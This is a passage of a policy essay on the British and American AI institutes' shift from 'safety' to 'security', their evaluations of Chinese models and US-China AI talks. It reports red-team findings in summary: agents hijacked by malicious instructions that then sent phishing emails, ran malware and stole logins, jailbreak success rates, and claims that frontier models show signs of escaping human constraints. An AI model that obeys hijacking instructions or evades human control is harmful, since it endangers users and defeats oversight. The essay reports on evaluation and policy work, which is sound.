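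Yet the UK government had suggested in the 2023 founding paper that the institute might develop ways of measuring "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society", and might collect and share data on how people use AI. In a 2025 report, the AI Security Institute wrote that it looked at social effects closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The 2023 suggestion was only an example of a possible project, and the institute may not have pursued it anyway, but the 2025 report's scope excludes much of what the suggestion covered.

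The economic part of that work has moved to another institute, which the government modelled on the security institute. This may even be an improvement, because the Treasury and its economists know more about tax and wages than people who test models for hacking skills. But dividing the work can also lead to some of it being neglected. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the security institute's director that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that the meeting was central to an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute had a busy summer, so the delay is weak evidence of neglect, but the request shows that MPs still expected the institute to help with questions about jobs.

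### Institutes that kept "safety" in their names

Other countries give some idea of what might have happened without the new names. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, included fairness in its guide to evaluating AI, alongside security and privacy. Australia founded its institute after both renamings and still chose "safety". It asked the institute to look at both the risks inside advanced models and the harms people suffer from their use. A government could evidently keep present harms and catastrophic risk in one remit. Despite their different names, the British and Australian institutes signed an agreement in May 2026.

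Keeping the wider remit did not bring much money. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, roughly a twelfth of the British institute's funding per year. The change to "security" does not explain Britain's lead, since Britain already claimed in 2023 to invest more in the safety of advanced AI than any other nation.

South Korea is the best comparison for the survival argument, because it shows that an institute with "safety" in its title can survive a change of governing party. A conservative government opened the country's AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and parliament passed a law the following month that gave it a legal basis. The opposition won the presidency in June 2025, and the institute continued under the same name. But the Korean institute had a statute to protect it, which the American institute still lacks, and Korean politicians had not made "safety" a partisan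 word. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in Washington.

The European Union's AI Office differs most from the others because it enforces a law, the AI Act, which lets it demand information from the developers of the most capable models and fine them. The Act also defines systemic risk broadly, including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a study of six systems of AI oversight, rated Britain's ability to correct or stop a dangerous AI system as "failing" and the EU's as "adequate". These ratings are one person's judgments, and the British weakness is a lack of legal powers, which predates the renaming. Rost also wrote that the renaming excluded "broader societal harms" from the British institute's scope, but the institute's work on persuasion and emotional reliance contradicts this.

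The EU has separated bias from catastrophic risk much as Britain did. Its 2025 code of practice requires developers of general-purpose models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The British institute, now focused on security, works on all four. Developers must consider other risks under the code too, but competition between developers is not one of the four. Bias falls mainly under a different part of the AI Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit and whose key obligations the EU has postponed. European officials put much the same dangers first despite having a broad legal remit and no pressure to drop the word "safety", so the British institute might well have done the same under its old name.

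## Rivalry with China in evaluations, standards and diplomacy

If the rivalry argument is right, published tests should be harsher on Chinese models than on American ones, their findings should help to sell American systems, and technical contact with China should fall. The American institute's record broadly fits the first two predictions. The third looks wrong, because by November 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to compare testing methods. Much of the rivalry also began before the institutes were renamed, and in Washington it probably shaped the institute's new remit more than the remit increased the rivalry.

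### The evaluation of DeepSeek's models

On 30 September 2025 the institute published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that the institute had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. The American models did better on almost everything:

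- **Ability.** The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
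- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives.

The political result is the hardest to interpret. In a later evaluation, CAISI explained its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model goes along with when asked a question from a fixed set. A ratio of four to one doesn't show how high either score was, since 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% would both produce it. In the later evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went along with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so these scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's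 from September.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer who makes AI models without content restrictions, attacked the evaluation as protectionism. He stressed that the institute had found no backdoors or spyware, and accused it of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and the downloadable model, which anyone can run without sending data anywhere. He also objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks and that the institute had not tested American models for American bias.

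Some of this criticism is fair. A score that counts only the Chinese government's talking points can't show whether American models favour Washington's. But a hijacked agent is dangerous wherever the model runs, so his point about downloads doesn't weaken the most serious finding. He was also wrong that the institute had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. He might have done better to ask how gpt-oss scored, since NIST's summary gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models.

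Independent tests support the finding on political content. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how readily 19 models complied with requests involving harmless claims and requests involving 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving the harmless claims and 18% of those involving the critical ones, the largest drop of any model. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than ten percentage points. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on China differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but that the version of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not show this difference. Hartford's distinction between ways of running the model therefore matters for censorship, even if it matters less for hijacking.

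The institute cautioned that its measurements had known limitations and that including models in its report did not "assert their superiority over any other model", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ignored these cautions in NIST's announcement, saying the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Within days, politicians were using the institute's useful security research to argue for buying American.

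### Later tests of Chinese models

The institute's next evaluations were less favorable to American companies. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. That reversed the earlier finding on cost. The institute would have had no reason to publish this result if it existed only to promote American products.

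The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The institute combined its benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. Every 200 points on the ability scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

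The institute committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which partly answers the suspicion that it picks tests to make China look bad. It also kept some tasks private. This makes its work harder to check, as Hartford complained, but stops developers from training their models on those tasks.

In July 2026 the institute published two more assessments. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an American model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The institute added that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however good they are.

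The second assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was done jointly with the British institute and covered another Moonshot model a few days before the company planned to release its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20.

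The two institutes described these results as preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Both July assessments came out during the White House's halt on the institute's public reports. Either the halt did not cover Chinese models, or officials made exceptions for them. The assessments included American models only for comparison. In late 2024, when the institute still had "safety" in its name, it published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart. This change in what the institute publishes is better evidence for the rivalry argument than anything in the DeepSeek evaluation. The institute may test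 American models just as rigorously in private, but outsiders mostly learn about the faults of Chinese ones.

A security remit doesn't have to produce this pattern, since Britain's AI Security Institute has published tests of both American and Chinese models. It wrote that it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. A tester worried about criminals would choose them for that reason whatever country they came from.

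American politicians have continued to treat the safety of Chinese models as part of a commercial contest. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models might behave in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Safety advocates have that concern about every advanced model, but the committee headed its first set of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". It also found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because of their low cost, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim a year earlier that American AI dominated.

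### American dominance and shared standards

In June 2025 the Commerce Department made securing American dominance of international AI standards one of the institute's duties. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a model or reporting the results. If foreign buyers and regulators adopt methods that American companies already use, those companies can sell abroad without changing much. The International Organization for Standardization, the best-known body in this field, gives each member country one vote, so the United States cannot impose its preferences on its own and has to offer methods that other countries find useful.

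That makes the aim more compatible with shared testing than it sounds. An American method that spreads because it works well could still make AI safer, and Japanese or British testers can use it on American models. Officials would do harm if they supported a weaker standard because it suits American companies, or withheld a good method from rivals, but there is little evidence so far that they have done either. The approach still has limits, since China is very unlikely to accept the CCP alignment score as an international measure of AI quality.

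The institute has meanwhile kept working with allies on common methods. NIST's news listings include both a set of shared testing practices from an international network of institutes and evaluations of Chinese models. The same small office was helping to write rules for fair measurement while publishing material for a contest with China. Foreign partners may reasonably wonder which aim would take priority if the two conflicted.

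### From Bletchley to Paris and Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, when governments first met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, China joined the United States, Britain and more than 20 other countries in declaring that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. But China was never part of the institutes' own network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It built on a statement that governments had issued at a summit in Seoul that May. The American and British institutes therefore did their joint technical work without China even when both had "safety" in their names.

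The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned in his speech against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments. Three days after the summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

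Safety advocates lost little when the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, even if the refusal looks like rivalry getting in the way of safety. The statement said far less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley declaration had, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. The two governments also had different reasons for refusing. Vance objected to rules that might slow the industry down, while British officials wanted the statement to say more about the dangers, or at least the security dangers.

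The summits' names suggest that the move away from "safety" was wider than the two renamings. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Many governments wanted to talk about investment and the benefits of AI as well as its risks, but neither France nor India was adopting a security agenda.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name, but did not replace it with "security". In December 2025 its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and announced that Britain would coordinate its work. All the founding members were still listed, so the change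 may have been a concession to keep the United States involved, though no official said so.

The network seems to have remained active. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network summarised points of agreement on evaluating AI before the Delhi summit. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that it issued guidance on best practice after a later meeting in Seoul. Agreement among ten members on how to test a model is useful for safety advocates, but it doesn't bind China, whose developers make many of the most capable models that anyone can download.

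### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The strongest evidence against the rivalry argument is that Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Before the first meeting, in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) conceded that some scepticism about official AI talks was justified, but thought the latest models had changed the situation. It said these models could find security flaws that experts had missed for decades, that Chinese models would soon do the same, and that criminals could use a model from either country to attack banks in both.

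The US and Chinese governments took up a narrow danger first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue between the governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. The roadmap predicted that disputes over access, verification and relative advantage would make the talks fragile.

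In July Bessent threatened sanctions if Chinese companies had built their models by copying American ones. *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted a researcher who said such claims would complicate cooperation on technology.

The talks went ahead anyway, and at their September summit in Washington the two leaders agreed on regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders did not reach a formal AI agreement. An incident channel is still worth having, because if an AI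 agent from one country accidentally broke into another country's power grid, a quick explanation could stop the victim from treating it as an attack.

In November the subject widened to testing. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That comes closer to addressing loss of control than any of the American institute's published duties. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

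After the summit, Bessent announced the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips the same week. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but said competition had "nothing to do with" the military pledge.

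Rivals have made such bargains before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is wider because it covers major military operations in general, but outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a person really made a decision.

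### The Manchester Compact and the Qiushi essay

The British proposal is more ambitious. After reading the security institute's letter on the growing risks, Andy Burnham said he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office described four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about the risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

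Only part of the last guardrail is about security in the ordinary sense. The first is about loss of control, and the third is a call for the independent checks that safety advocates have wanted for years. Unlike the institutes' network, the G20 includes both China and the United States, so the standards that the British institute is drafting could reach governments it has never worked with closely. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. For now the compact is only a proposal, and because the G20 works by consensus, one large member could strip out its substance.

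There were signs that Beijing might listen to Burnham. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

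The essay does not set policy, and China has its own reasons to present itself as a responsible leader on AI. But Chinese officials can now discuss loss of control without going beyond what the party's own journal has printed. The journal and a British security institute raised much the same danger within weeks of each other, which makes it harder to argue that governments focused on security will recognise only threats from their enemies.

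### Whether the security frame helps limited deals

The American agreements with China support the claim that treating AI as a security issue makes limited deals easier. Both governments could see that they would lose if a criminal gang obtained a powerful hacking model, without accepting each other's values or agreeing on what fair or trustworthy AI means. Bias would have been a much harder subject, because the American institute counts a model's agreement with the CCP as a fault, while Chinese regulators require companies to censor criticism of the party.

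Evidence also supports the opposite claim, that a focus on security makes governments treat safety findings as secrets or weapons. The hacking benchmark that Trump ordered in June 2026 is classified. The White House kept new American models even from Britain, a close ally, for 17 days that autumn. American officials would be far more reluctant to show China how they test a model for hacking skills, because the results would reveal which attacks work.

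Both claims can be true because they apply to different kinds of exchange. A warning that an AI agent has escaped reveals very little. A method for checking whether a model obeys a shutdown order reveals somewhat more, but each side would want the other to have it. Results from hacking tests are nearly useless to a partner without the same details an attacker needs. The security frame therefore helps most with warnings and broad promises, and least with the detailed technical work the institutes do.

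The 1963 nuclear test treaty between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had the same limit. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. AI training and testing take place inside data centres, where outsiders can see very little, so serious restrictions on either would probably require the kind of inspections that security officials dislike.

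### Which came first

Most of the rivalry predates the security reframing, so it cannot be an effect of it. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before either institute existed, and the allied network excluded China from the start. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 alarmed American officials months before they renamed their institute and gave it duties aimed at rivals.

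The DeepSeek evaluation has a similar history. NIST described it as a response to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration told the institute to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The president could have given the same order if the office had still been called the AI Safety Institute. But the new remit made such work a permanent duty, so evaluations of Chinese models became routine and continued even when officials had stopped other reports.

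Britain is the best available comparison. Its institute has "security" in its name, but ministers never told it to win a contest over standards, and it has published unwelcome findings about American models as well as Chinese ones. This suggests that the bias in what the American institute publishes comes more from the administration's aim of dominance than from the decision to treat AI as a security problem. The comparison is imperfect because Britain has few frontier developers of its own to protect. If a company like OpenAI were based in London, the British government might have been more selective about which results it let the institute publish.
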